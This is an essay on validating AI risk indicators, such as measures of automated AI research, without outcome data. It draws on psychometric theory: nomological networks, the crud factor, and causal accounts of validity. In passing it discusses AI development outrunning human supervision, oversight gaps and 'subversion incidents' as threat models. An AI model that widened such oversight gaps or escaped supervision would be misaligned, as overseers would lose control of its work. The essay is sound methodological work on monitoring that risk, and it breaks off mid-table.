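# Nomological networks and argument-based validation for AI risk indicators without outcome data

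## Indicators with no outcome to check them against

An AI risk indicator is a measurement that people treat as a sign that a harmful event involving AI is approaching. An AI system's score on a test of research skill can be one, and so can the share of a company's research spending that goes to equipment instead of staff. People usually test an indicator by comparing its past readings with what happened afterwards. This is impossible for some of the events that worry AI researchers, because those events have never happened.

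Psychologists faced a related problem in the 1950s. They had tests of anxiety and hostility but no agreed independent measure of either to check the tests against. They therefore developed other grounds for trusting a score, based on how it relates to other measures and how sound the reasoning from score to conclusion is. This theory is part of psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Whether it can help with AI risk indicators depends largely on what exactly is missing for checking them.

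An indicator of automated AI research, for example, measures how much of the work of building AI systems those systems can do themselves. People read a high value as a warning that AI development may accelerate beyond human supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of such measures, from evaluations of research skill, which it treats as leading indicators, to records of how researchers spend their time.

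The score in this example is the indicator. It is meant to reflect a construct, the capacity to do AI research without people, which nobody observes directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test ...", and the definition works as well for AI systems. The outcome is the event itself, development that outruns supervision. A criterion is an accepted independent measure of the thing of interest that an investigator can check the indicator against.

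### Checking a test against a criterion

Suppose an employer gives every applicant for a factory job a test with wooden blocks. The employer, as Cronbach and Meehl remark, does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. What matters is the work, so a year later the employer counts each worker's output and computes the correlation between output and test score:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{s_X \, s_Y}$$

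Here X is the test score and Y the output. The covariance in the numerator is the average, across workers, of the score's deviation from its mean times the output's deviation from its mean. It is positive when high scorers tend to produce a lot. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which measure how widely scores and outputs spread, removes the units and keeps r between −1 and +1. At −1 or +1 the points fall exactly on a straight line, and at 0 there is no linear relation, though there may be a curved one. Squaring r gives the proportion of the variation in output that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for, so a correlation of .50 accounts for a quarter of it.

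The correlation is evidence of predictive validity because the employer collected the criterion after the test. If the employer had tested people already on the job and measured their output the same week, the correlation would be evidence of concurrent validity. Investigators often want evidence of concurrent validity when they hope to replace one measure with a cheaper one, such as dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test.

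In practice, employers have output figures only for the people they hired, who mostly scored well, and this narrower range of scores lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the usual corrections had often been too large. Most of the procedures that had ranked high still did, but their average correlations with job performance dropped by .10 to .20. Specialists had to revise their figures by that much even with decades of data and a criterion that employers routinely record.

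Content validation doesn't require a criterion. The investigator defines a universe of tasks and shows that the test samples it fairly. If a job consists of typing letters, a test of typing letters needs little further justification. An indicator of automated AI research could in principle be supported this way, but the universe of tasks is large, and Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of the work, such as coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. Even a perfect sample would show only that an AI system can do the tasks, not how the world would change if it did them.

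Both kinds of validity differ from reliability, which is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. An exam marked with a wrong answer key can be perfectly reliable, since it gives the same wrong marks every time. Poor reliability limits how well a score can predict an outcome, because random error predicts nothing. Evaluators can establish good reliability without outcome data by running the same AI system through the same test twenty times and looking at the spread of scores. Reliability is therefore among the easiest properties to document for a risk indicator, but even perfect reliability does not show that high scores precede any particular outcome.

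The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), issued jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other bodies, applies validity to an interpretation of scores for a stated use, and treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. A research benchmark may therefore have good support as a way of ranking AI systems but none as a warning.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the whole scheme to AI evaluation, where the predictive question is whether a score forecasts performance in deployment. For a coding benchmark, this question can be answered, because companies deploy the models and can see whether the code works.

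### An outcome that has never varied

Suppose someone has tracked the indicator of automated AI research every month for five years. The indicator rose from 10 to 80, but development never outran supervision, so the outcome is zero in all sixty months. Because the outcome never varies, its covariance with the indicator and its standard deviation are both zero. The correlation is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

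The correlation is then undefined, not zero. A correlation of zero would be evidence against the indicator, because it would mean that the event happened as often after low readings as after high ones. But monthly rainfall in Lisbon would also have an undefined correlation with that column, so these data cannot distinguish an excellent indicator from a worthless one. Other statistics don't help much. For instance, the proportion of events preceded by a warning has a denominator of zero.

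Sixty months without the event still provide some information, because they can count against a warning that gives a date and a probability. If a forecaster had used the indicator to put the chance of the event at 50 percent in each of ten successive months, and those forecasts were right, the chance of ten months without the event would be about one in a thousand. Ten such months would therefore be strong evidence against the forecasts. A period without the event cannot show that a warning was right, though, and it is only weak evidence against a warning that the event is "approaching", which is how people tend to read risk indicators.

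Waiting for data doesn't help much either. One event in sixty months would make the correlation computable, but the result would depend on the reading in a single month. And if the outcome is bad enough, getting even one data point means that the event everyone wanted to avoid has already happened.

### The regress of criteria

Even where a criterion exists, someone can question its validity. If the employer measures output by a supervisor's ratings, those ratings may partly reflect who gets on with the supervisor. The employer can check the ratings against units shipped, but units shipped depend on which machine a worker was given, so that measure needs checking too. Cronbach and Meehl used the phrase "infinite frustration" for trying to relate every criterion to some more ultimate standard. Michael Kane, who later developed the argument-based approach to validation, pointed to the same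 regress.

In their clinical example, an investigator wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's rating of rigidity as the criterion. One patient does not count dots and seems easygoing, but the psychiatrist still rates him "rigid", explaining that he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots seems about as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so calling one the test and the other the criterion is only a convention.

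Sometimes a test even becomes the standard for judging the criterion that first supported it. Early users of Binet's intelligence scale valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if three teachers complained about the stupidity of a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists would look for what was distorting the teachers' judgment.

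In practice the regress stops when people agree to accept a criterion as good enough. The employer can stop at output, if output is what the employer actually wants. An AI catastrophe would also be a stopping point, since nobody would demand a further criterion to establish that it mattered, but it is unavailable as a criterion. An investigator can substitute a milder event that does occur, such as the "AI subversion incidents" that Chan and colleagues want companies to track, and correlate the indicator with that. But then somebody has to show that subversion incidents are themselves a sign of development outrunning supervision, which restarts the regress.

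### Three ways for a criterion to be missing

No single behaviour defines a psychological construct such as hunger. An experimenter can record the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept hours as equivalent, because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent. Clinical constructs posed a harder problem. The committee on test standards to which Cronbach and Meehl belonged wrote that for many of them, the question was whether any criterion existed at all. Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. They called this system of laws the nomological network.

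A criterion can also be missing because the event has not happened yet. Even if everyone agreed on what would count as AI development outrunning supervision, and on how to recognise it, there would still be no outcome data to check an indicator against.

Acting on a warning can also prevent the event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in hospital patients with sepsis. Doctors who see a high forecast give fluids and hydrocortisone straight away. If the treatment works, blood pressure holds, and the model will later seem to have exaggerated the risk, especially if the treatment is very effective. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that this happens because the developers derived the predictions from patients whose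 doctors were not yet acting on the model. Intelligence agencies face the same problem. In an example from The Defense Post, officials hear of a planned attack on a concert and add security, and no attack comes. The tip may have been false, or the guards may have deterred the attackers.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with failing lungs a 9 percent chance of survival. Doctors so advised withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, the patients die, and the deaths appear to confirm the model.

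Hospitals can deal with this by testing a model on records from before anyone used it, or by randomly assigning some wards to work with the model and others to work without it. Neither option is obviously available for AI risk indicators. No earlier record contains the event, and a handful of companies that watch and copy one another are a poor substitute for a set of wards. Chan and colleagues also propose their metrics so that companies and governments will act on them, for example by investing more in oversight or requiring a minimum of human involvement. If they act and supervision keeps pace, the indicator will look like a false alarm.

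Psychometric theory developed around constructs that no single behaviour defines. AI risk indicators may well share that problem, since no one behaviour defines the capacity to do AI research without people, but they also often concern an event that has not happened, or one that the warning itself may help to prevent. Psychologists had plenty of observations to work with, and could compare a test of anxiety with how people behaved before exams or whether they went to clinics. Cronbach and Meehl also considered novel situations. They wrote that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in circumstances where nobody knows the test's correlation with anything, and must rely on what psychologists have learned about anxiety in general. Readers of AI risk indicators hope to do something similar, but the counsellor's general knowledge comes from many people in many situations, some of them much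 like the new one.

### Measurement and consequence

Any claim that an indicator warns of an unprecedented event depends on whether the indicator measures the construct and whether the construct leads to the event. A record of successful prediction would make it much less important to separate these questions. For example, an employer whose block test reliably identifies good workers can use it without knowing why it works. Without such a record, each question needs its own evidence. Psychometrics deals mainly with measurement, and it is harder to say how much it can contribute to showing that the construct leads to the event.

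A test could measure an AI system's research ability perfectly without showing whether that ability will make AI progress self-sustaining. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI can assist research from the stronger claims that better AI reinforces that assistance and that the research process becomes autonomous enough to sustain its own improvement. Evidence of assistance establishes neither of the stronger claims. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold above which gains in research ability lead to self-sustaining progress. To reach it, each gain must add enough to later research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Existing evaluations measure components of that loop, but they do not yet identify how much an improvement in research ability speeds up later development, which is needed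 to tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

The event involves a loss of supervision as well as acceleration. Chan and colleagues analyse this loss as an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because automated researchers produce more work to review and companies may employ fewer people to review it. It could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time for checking and providing better tools for it. A high reading could therefore precede either worse or better supervision, even if the indicator measured automation perfectly.

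## The nomological network

Psychologists have worked on the measurement question the longest. Between 1950 and 1954, the American Psychological Association's committee on test standards tried to decide what evidence a publisher should have before releasing a test. Aptitude tests caused little trouble, because an employer or a school could supply a criterion to check scores against. Projective tests were harder. In the Rorschach, for example, a person describes what they see in ink blots and a clinician infers hidden impulses from the answers. A subcommittee of Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman considered how the standards could apply to such tests and came up with the idea of construct validity.

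Psychologists cannot observe a hidden impulse, so they cannot check a patient's ink-blot responses against it. According to Cronbach and Meehl, test developers had either left such tests unvalidated or offered "a finespun network of rationalizations" as if it were evidence. A clinician with enough theory can always explain afterwards why a patient's answers fit the diagnosis. Cronbach and Meehl wanted psychologists to be able to draw inferences about things they could not observe, but only by a procedure that could also produce evidence against the test.

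### Six principles

Their procedure rests on six principles about scientific concepts in general:

1. To make clear what something is means to state the laws in which it occurs. The interlocking laws that make up a theory are its nomological network, from the Greek *nomos*, law.
2. A law can link one observable quantity to another, a construct to an observable quantity, or one construct to another. It can be exact or merely statistical.
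3. A construct is scientifically admissible only if it occurs in a network where at least some laws involve observable quantities. A long derivation may separate the construct from the observations.
4. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to its network or making the existing ones more definite.
5. Adding a construct or a relation is justified if it yields new laws that observation confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. When observations do not fit, the scientist has some freedom in choosing which part of the network to change.
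6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although no thermometer works for both.

Anxiety can illustrate the three kinds of law in a nomological network. "Students whose palms sweat before one exam also sweat before another" links two observable quantities. "Anxious people sweat more when threatened" links a construct to an observable quantity, and "anxious people are prone to depression" links two constructs. Investigators can't check the last law directly, so they have to combine it with laws that connect anxiety and depression to things people do, and then derive a prediction they can observe.

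Cronbach and Meehl insisted that this derivation consist of "explicit, public steps of inference". Otherwise two people can agree on all the data and still disagree about the test. In their example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. The term "automated AI research" can cause the same problem. Some people use it when AI systems write most of the code, and others only when no person chooses the experiments.

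Calling the network's statements "laws" overstated what psychology could provide. Cronbach and Meehl took their account of laws from logical positivism, a philosophy of science. They admitted in 1955 that their field worked with crude and half-explicit formulations, and that nobody could say precisely what anxiety was until they knew all the laws involving it. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, quotes a blunter statement Cronbach made in 1989: "It was pretentious to dress up our immature science in positivist language." Shepard suggests calling the network a conceptual network instead, and keeps the practice of stating hypotheses and looking for evidence against them.

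Few psychologists have drawn such networks. Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNS*, attribute this to the limited number of questions people will answer, which means researchers usually validate between 7 and 30 questionnaire items at a time. Fatigue does not limit AI systems in this way. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that it is easy to run many more benchmarks on the same language model. Researchers now mostly begin with the benchmark, but Freiesleben argues that they should draw the network before they write the tests.

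### Test X

The worked example in the 1955 article uses an imaginary test called X. An experimenter tells students that they have failed a psychology exam and measures how much their palms sweat. Scores on X correlate .50 with the sweating. That correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they need to consider other explanations for the correlation. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and the students who care most about grades might sweat most when they hear about a bad one. An experimenter could separate these explanations by threatening the students with a loss of money, which should still make anxious students sweat but has little to do with academic ambition.

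Cronbach and Meehl then add results from further imaginary studies:

| What X is compared with | Correlation with X |
|---|---|
| Palm sweating after news of a failed exam | .50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is | .45 |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock | .55 |
| The Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire | .68 |
| Social class, vocational aim, value-orientation | negligible |

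Average scores on X also differ between groups of patients in roughly the expected order. Students who sweat at the threat of failing psychology also tend to sweat at the threat of failing mathematics, with a correlation of .60. This correlation is only weak evidence against academic aspiration, since an ambitious student would dread both. The negligible correlations are stronger evidence, because ambitious students should stand out in their career aims and values, and high scorers on X do not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore consider it "fairly safe" to reject aspiration.

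None of the positive correlations is high enough for the other measure to serve as a criterion. Even the .68 correlation with the Taylor scale accounts for only 46 percent of the variation in scores. The case for X depends on the whole pattern, including the absence of correlations that a rival explanation implied. It also depends on the theory of anxiety, which must fit all the positive correlations without implying any that the studies did not find.

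This pattern counts against the test measuring academic aspiration, but it would fit a test of general emotional distress about as well as a test of anxiety. People in distress also seem tense and work badly under shock, and in the example depressed patients have the second-highest average score. This problem can arise even with carefully developed questionnaires. Larsen and colleagues trained a language model to place questionnaire items near each other when they measure the same construct, and applied it to 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items from an American health questionnaire. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was .75 among the anxiety items, .78 among the depression items, and still .68 between the two sets. "I felt indecisive" belongs to the anxiety scale and "I had trouble making decisions" to the depression scale. When the researchers placed all 66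 items in a much larger network of health questions, most of them landed on a single dimension of emotional distress.

These similarities come from the wording of the items, not from patients' answers, so they are indirect evidence about anxiety itself. Still, they suggest that comparing X with depression is much more important than comparing it with social class. A near-zero correlation is informative only if it tests a rival explanation that someone might seriously believe.

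### Bounds on a creativity test

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as a matter of degree. They wanted investigators to estimate what proportion of the variation in test scores comes from the construct. An exact figure is rarely available, because no measure corresponds closely enough to the construct, but other correlations can set limits on it.

Suppose that a new test is supposed to measure creativity, and that its author defines creativity as something independent of knowledge. The test turns out to correlate .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring gives .16, so at least 16 percent of the variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity as the author defines it, which leaves at most 84 percent. The test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle in which people have to improvise a hat rack. The puzzle is an imperfect measure of creativity but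 a relevant one, and squaring .60 gives .36. Creativity therefore seems to account for somewhere between 36 and 84 percent of the variation:

$$.60^2 = .36 \;\le\; \text{proportion due to creativity} \;\le\; 1 - .40^2 = .84$$

(Strictly, these are proportions of the reliable variation, what remains after setting aside random error.)

Both limits rest on assumptions. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative because handiness with tools may both help people with the hat rack and raise their test scores, in which case some of the 36 percent reflects handiness. The upper limit depends on the definition of creativity. Someone who thinks creative people draw on what they know would have no reason to subtract the 16 percent.

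Further studies can narrow the range. If the test also correlated .30 with handwriting speed, and handwriting speed was unrelated to both creativity and arithmetic, it would account for another 9 percent of the variance and the upper limit would fall to 75 percent. But even a range of 36 to 84 percent is worth reporting, because it shows the user that the test might measure mostly creativity or mostly something else.

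Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that psychologists hardly ever do this. Most articles include a vague statement that earlier work has demonstrated a measure's construct validity, as if validity were a yes-or-no question. The few studies Schimmack cites that did attempt an estimate suggest that only about 30 to 50 percent of the variation in rating scales reflects the intended construct. As a remedy, Schimmack recommends structural equation models, which are sets of equations that link unobserved constructs to observed scores and to one another. An investigator fits all the equations at once to the whole table of correlations. Schimmack thinks that Cronbach and Meehl would have called their network a structural equation model if the technique had existed in 1955.

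### When a prediction fails

Suppose test X had shown no relation to sweating. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong that anxious people sweat under threat, or the study may have been flawed, for example because the students did not believe the news about the exam.

Meehl later put the difficulty in logical form. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he considers an experiment on whether anxiety makes introverts and extraverts differ in their desire for company. The experimenter makes students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they got an F, and then scores the stories they tell about a set of pictures for signs of wanting to be with other people. The prediction follows only from several premises taken together:

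$$T \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge C_p \wedge C_n \;\Rightarrow\; (O_1 \supset O_2)$$

T is the theory. A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary assumptions, here that the stories reveal a desire for company and that a false F makes students anxious. Cₚ is the assumption that other things are equal, and Cₙ is a correct description of what the experimenter did. The expression in brackets means that if O₁ is observed then O₂ will be too. If O₁ occurs without O₂, we can conclude only that at least one of the five premises is false.

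The premises here are uncertain. A student who always gets As may be furious at the F and not anxious at all, while a student who often fails may not care. Suppose each of the five premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, and the prediction fails whenever any of them is false. The chance that all five are true is then only about 33 percent, so the prediction will probably fail even if the theory is probably right. A failure lowers the probability of the theory only from 80 percent to about 70 percent.

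When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl would decide whether to blame the test or the theory by looking at what else supports each. The investigator should give up the interpretation of the test if many different kinds of evidence support the theory, and change the theory if the test has a long record of behaving as expected. They thought most cases in psychology lay in between. One of their examples uses the psychoanalytic theory that paranoia stems from repressed homosexuality. If paranoid patients do not give more of the Rorschach answers that clinicians took as signs of homosexuality, either the signs or the theory could be wrong. The finding shows only that nobody should use one to infer the other.

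When an AI benchmark result conflicts with theory, Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. Suppose a language model does extremely well on reasoning tasks but very badly on tests of working memory. The best-supported theory of human abilities links the two. The reasoning benchmark may be flawed, perhaps because the model saw the answers in training. But reasoning may also relate to memory differently in language models than in people, and accepting that would change what "reasoning" means when applied to a model. Freiesleben's advice seems sensible, but it leaves the investigator with an awkward choice between an immature test and a theory of human abilities that nobody has established for machines.

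Researchers can legitimately redefine a construct as evidence comes in. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who starts with seven tests of intelligence and finds that vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities go together, while reaction time and two other sensory or motor tests do not belong with them. The investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words, which explains why low scorers misread complex directions. Then the investigator finds that a test of arranging blocks, with instructions given in pantomime, also belongs with the first four, and has to change the definition again.

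An investigator who revises the network after every failure can make it fit anything. If they split anxiety into two types because the data looked better that way, they cannot then cite the same data in support of the split. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require fresh data for any revised network or rescored test, normally before the revision is published. Otherwise the investigator may have "gerrymandered" the laws to fit the peculiarities of one sample. Fresh data can be hard to get for an AI risk indicator. New models appear often enough, but researchers testing a revised network about how companies organise their research may have to wait years for a new set of companies or circumstances.

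A researcher may gamble that the test is right and the theory wrong, but Cronbach and Meehl argue that users should stop relying on a test when the evidence is negative. Until positive evidence arrives, they say, users should treat scores only as suggestions to follow up by other means. This rule suits a clinic, where there is usually time to learn more about the patient. It is harder to apply to a warning of catastrophe, because ignoring the indicator until the evidence arrives is also a decision.

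### Strong and weak programmes

In the late 1980s Cronbach distinguished two ways psychologists had applied the 1955 article. In the strong programme, an investigator makes the theory as explicit as possible and then deliberately challenges it. In the weak programme, the investigator correlates the test with whatever variables are available and welcomes any correlation.

Under the weak programme, the developer of test X would report its correlations with tenseness, shock and the Taylor scale and stop there. Under the strong programme, the developer would start from a rival explanation, such as academic aspiration or depression, and look for the result that would count most strongly against the anxiety interpretation. Weak validation was more common. In a passage Shepard quotes, Cronbach remarked that test manuals "rake together miscellaneous correlations" and rarely report sharp checks on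 rival hypotheses. Shepard thinks the theory of construct validation is partly to blame, because every treatise describes validation as a process that never ends, which gives practitioners an excuse to stop early.

A strong programme also makes widely varied predictions. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successes in very different situations, where each prediction relies on a largely separate part of the network, than to a series of similar successes. They also describe how evidence for some measures can support another. The psychologist E. K. Strong built a questionnaire with many scales, one per occupation, on the theory that people will be satisfied in a job if they share the interests of those already happy in it. He found that students with high engineering scores were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. That result alone provides little evidence about the artist scale,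 since artists' interests may settle later. But if thirty scales had all predicted careers as the theory implied, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

An untested risk indicator could in principle gain support from related indicators in the same way, if those indicators have predicted their own outcomes and a theory gives a reason to expect the untested one to do so too. Thirty successful forecasts of how AI systems perform on coding tasks would add little support for an indicator of lost supervision unless the theory connected the two.

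### The crud factor

The crud factor is a more serious problem for the weak programme than laziness. This is Meehl's name for the background correlation in the social sciences, where he argued that "everything correlates to some extent with everything else". The correlations are real, and they arise because a person's traits depend on many related causes, both genetic and environmental.

In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave 57,000 high school seniors a questionnaire about their families, plans, religion and hobbies. Meehl and a colleague, David Lykken, took 15 of the variables and compared each with every other. All 105 pairs were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a relation so strong. Splitting the hobbies and school clubs into separate variables raised the number of pairs to 990, of which 92 percent were significant. Among Baptist students, 83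 percent said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68 percent of Lutherans. Meehl could think of easy explanations for some of these relations, several competing explanations for others, and none for the rest.

*Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), a review of how psychologists have used the idea, notes that they often use it to dismiss effects that are significant only because the sample was very large. Meehl's point was broader. The scales of a widely used American personality questionnaire, some of which describe nearly opposite disorders, typically correlate at around .35 to .40, nearly as high as some of the correlations that support test X.

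Meehl also worked out how often a worthless theory would pass a typical test. In his example, a psychologist draws a theory from one pot and two variables from another, then declares at random that the theory implies a positive or a negative relation between them. The average correlation in the field, ignoring its sign, is assumed to be .30. The psychologist divides people into a high and a low half on one variable. In a normal distribution, the halves average about .8 standard deviations above and below the mean, a difference of 1.6. With a correlation of .30, the halves will differ on the other variable by .30 × 1.6 = .48 standard deviations. Meehl found that published studies typically had 37 people per group, which gives about a .64 chance of a significant difference. Because the psychologist guessed the direction at random, the chance of a significant result in the stated direction is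 half of this, .32. A theory with no truth in it therefore passes about one time in three, far more often than the one time in twenty that people might expect from the usual significance level.

A larger sample makes this problem worse. With a thousand people in each group, the difference would almost certainly be significant, and the worthless theory would pass half the time. But if a theory made a precise numerical prediction, such as a correlation between .60 and .65, a larger sample would make it harder to pass by luck. Meehl thought this contrast explained much of the difference between psychology and physics, where better measurement gives a theory a harder test.

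AI systems have their own likely sources of crud. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) considers a made-up benchmark called IntelliBench, whose scores correlate with those of other benchmarks of general intelligence. This might mean that they all measure intelligence, or that they all respond to model size and the amount of training data. If the older benchmarks do not measure intelligence, agreeing with them counts against IntelliBench.

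A further problem with indicators tracked over time is that any two quantities that rose steadily through the same years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. An index of automated AI research would correlate with spending on data centres, but also with cinema ticket prices if those had been rising. A network for such an indicator therefore needs predictions about timing, differences between companies, or relations that should be absent.

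### A network for automated AI research

The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose provide most of the parts of a small network. Its three constructs are the research capacity of AI systems, the extent of automation (how much of the work companies actually hand over to them) and the oversight gap. The observables are scores on research evaluations, researchers' logged hours, the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing equipment, and defects found after a review missed them.

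| Relation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research capacity to evaluation scores | Systems with higher scores also contribute more in controlled comparisons with human researchers | High scorers contribute no more than low scorers |
| Research capacity to extent of automation | When capacity rises, companies hand over more of the work within a stated time | Scores keep rising but people go on doing the same work |
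| Extent of automation to logged hours | Researchers spend less time writing code and running experiments | Companies report heavy use of AI but the hours hardly change |
| Logged hours to capital share | In companies where hands-on hours fall fastest, capital share rises fastest | The two vary independently across companies |
| Extent of automation to oversight gap | Where AI output grows faster than reviewing time, reviews miss a larger share of defects | The share of missed defects stays level or falls |
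| Evaluation scores to earlier publication of the answers | Weak: systems do about as well on new tasks as on equally hard tasks with published answers | Scores drop sharply on the new tasks |
| Capital share to chip prices | Weak: capital share moves little when only prices change | Capital share follows chip prices while logged hours stay flat |

The weak relations serve the same purpose as social class and vocational aim did for test X. If scores fall sharply on new tasks, the evaluation has been measuring memory. The prediction about chip prices may well fail, since a company that pays more for the same chips spends a larger share of its budget on equipment even if no work has moved from people to machines. That failure would be useful because it would show that capital share must be corrected for prices before it is read as a sign of automation.

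Freiesleben uses emotional intelligence as an example of something that should be unrelated to reasoning. A weak relation with emotional intelligence could be added here, but it would have to be tested among models of similar size and training. Larger models with more training data may do better on both kinds of test, so a correlation across models of very different sizes would be weak evidence about the research evaluation.

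The prediction that companies hand over more work as capacity rises is the easiest to protect from failure. Chan and colleagues note that difficulties in fitting AI into real work, which they call integration frictions, may keep good benchmark results from turning into higher productivity. If scores rise and companies don't hand over more work, a defender of the evaluation can say that frictions were larger than expected. In Meehl's notation, the defender is blaming the assumption that other things are equal. The defender may be correct, but the prediction can only fail if someone has stated beforehand how long the delay should be and has measured the frictions separately.

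The link to the oversight gap is the least definite in the network. Automation could widen or narrow the gap, so a prediction that allowed for both could never be proved wrong. The table therefore gives a narrower prediction, about companies where AI output outgrows the time people have to review it. Even this is hard to test, because a company learns of missed defects only when something later reveals them, and a falling count could mean better review or worse detection.

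Some of the necessary data already exist. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has reported figures on its contributors' productivity, the role of AI in its development work, and its ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do there. The paper also raises the question of what value of such metrics would indicate excessive risk. The relations in the table concern only directions and differences, so confirming all of them would not answer it. Setting a threshold would require knowing how large an oversight gap can become before people lose control of the research, and there are no observations of that relation to include in the network.

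## Whether a construct must exist and cause the scores

Even if every prediction in that table came true, there might still be no such thing as research capacity, only separate skills that happened to improve together. Cronbach and Meehl did not have to rule this out, because for them a construct is whatever occupies the right place in the network. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this approach and proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

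### The causal account

The argument for this definition has two premises. The first is that nobody can measure what does not exist, so "This test measures attitudes to nuclear energy" and "there are no attitudes" cannot both be true. The second is that the attribute being measured must cause the instrument's readings. A thermometer measures temperature because warmth makes the mercury expand. If temperature made no difference to the height of the mercury, the thermometer would be measuring something else, or nothing. Both conditions are therefore necessary. Borsboom and colleagues also treat them as jointly sufficient, since a test that meets both does respond to the attribute, even if only weakly.

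Validity is then a fact about the test that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. It is also all or nothing, whereas Cronbach and Meehl treated it as a matter of degree. Validation means finding out whether the test is valid, and Borsboom and his co-authors want it to focus on the processes through which the attribute affects the scores. For test X, this would mean studying how an anxious student comes to choose one answer over another. None of the correlations in the 1955 example is direct evidence about that process.

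The claim that a construct causes the scores concerns differences between people. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that this claim does not carry over to a single person unless the investigator also models what goes on within that person. For instance, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist who speeds up will probably make more. Similarly, a comparison of thirty AI systems at one moment may not be a good guide to how one company's systems change over five years.

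Their main objection to the nomological network is that psychology has no network strict enough to determine what a construct refers to. Suppose the network states that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. An IQ test then correlates .50 with a knowledge test and −.40 with months spent in prison, so the observed relations match the stated ones. But years of schooling, which is a different construct, might fit both relations just as well. Physics may have theories restrictive enough to single out one quantity. The small network for automated AI research is not restrictive enough, since "general usefulness to programmers" could replace "research capacity" in several rows without changing the predictions.

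Even a very high correlation between test scores and an attribute does not show that the test measures the attribute. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but bathroom scales do not measure height. The loudness of thunder may correlate almost perfectly with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the size and distance of the discharge, but they are different things. Conversely, if all the rods in a workshop are the same length, their measured lengths cannot correlate with anything, even though the metre stick measures each one correctly.

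In *The end of construct validity* (2009), Borsboom and other colleagues went further and argued against the view that validity belongs to interpretations of scores and reflects the strength of the evidence for them. Eighteenth-century chemists had good evidence for their measurements of phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off. On the evidential view, their interpretations were valid until chemists abandoned the theory, even though phlogiston never existed. The view also allows the interpretation that a test measures nothing to be highly valid. In Borsboom's example, a test's only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130, and there could be excellent evidence that the answers reflect no psychological attribute.

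*Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) uses phlogiston, a substance once supported by evidence but later found not to exist, as a counterexample to Kane's view that validity depends on how well evidence supports the claims people draw from scores. Kane has objected that talk of truth seems hollow in many testing situations. This is reasonable for a school exam, where the practical question is whether to pass a student. It is less reassuring for a warning of catastrophe, because a well-supported but false interpretation can do as much damage as a careless one. Still, people can check whether an interpretation is true only by looking at evidence, so requiring that the construct exist and cause the scores makes the aim clearer but no easier to reach.

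### Two measures with the same correlations

An imaginary case shows what the definition adds. Thirty AI systems differ in how much computation went into training them, and among these thirty, research capacity rises exactly in step with training computation. Measure A gives each system new research problems and counts how many it solves. Measure B estimates training computation from the developer's electricity bills. The two contain the same amount of random error, and their correlations with everything else are identical:

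| Compared with | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a coding benchmark | .70 | .70 |
| Hours the system saves human researchers | .60 | .60 |
| Number of languages on the developer's website | .00 | .00 |

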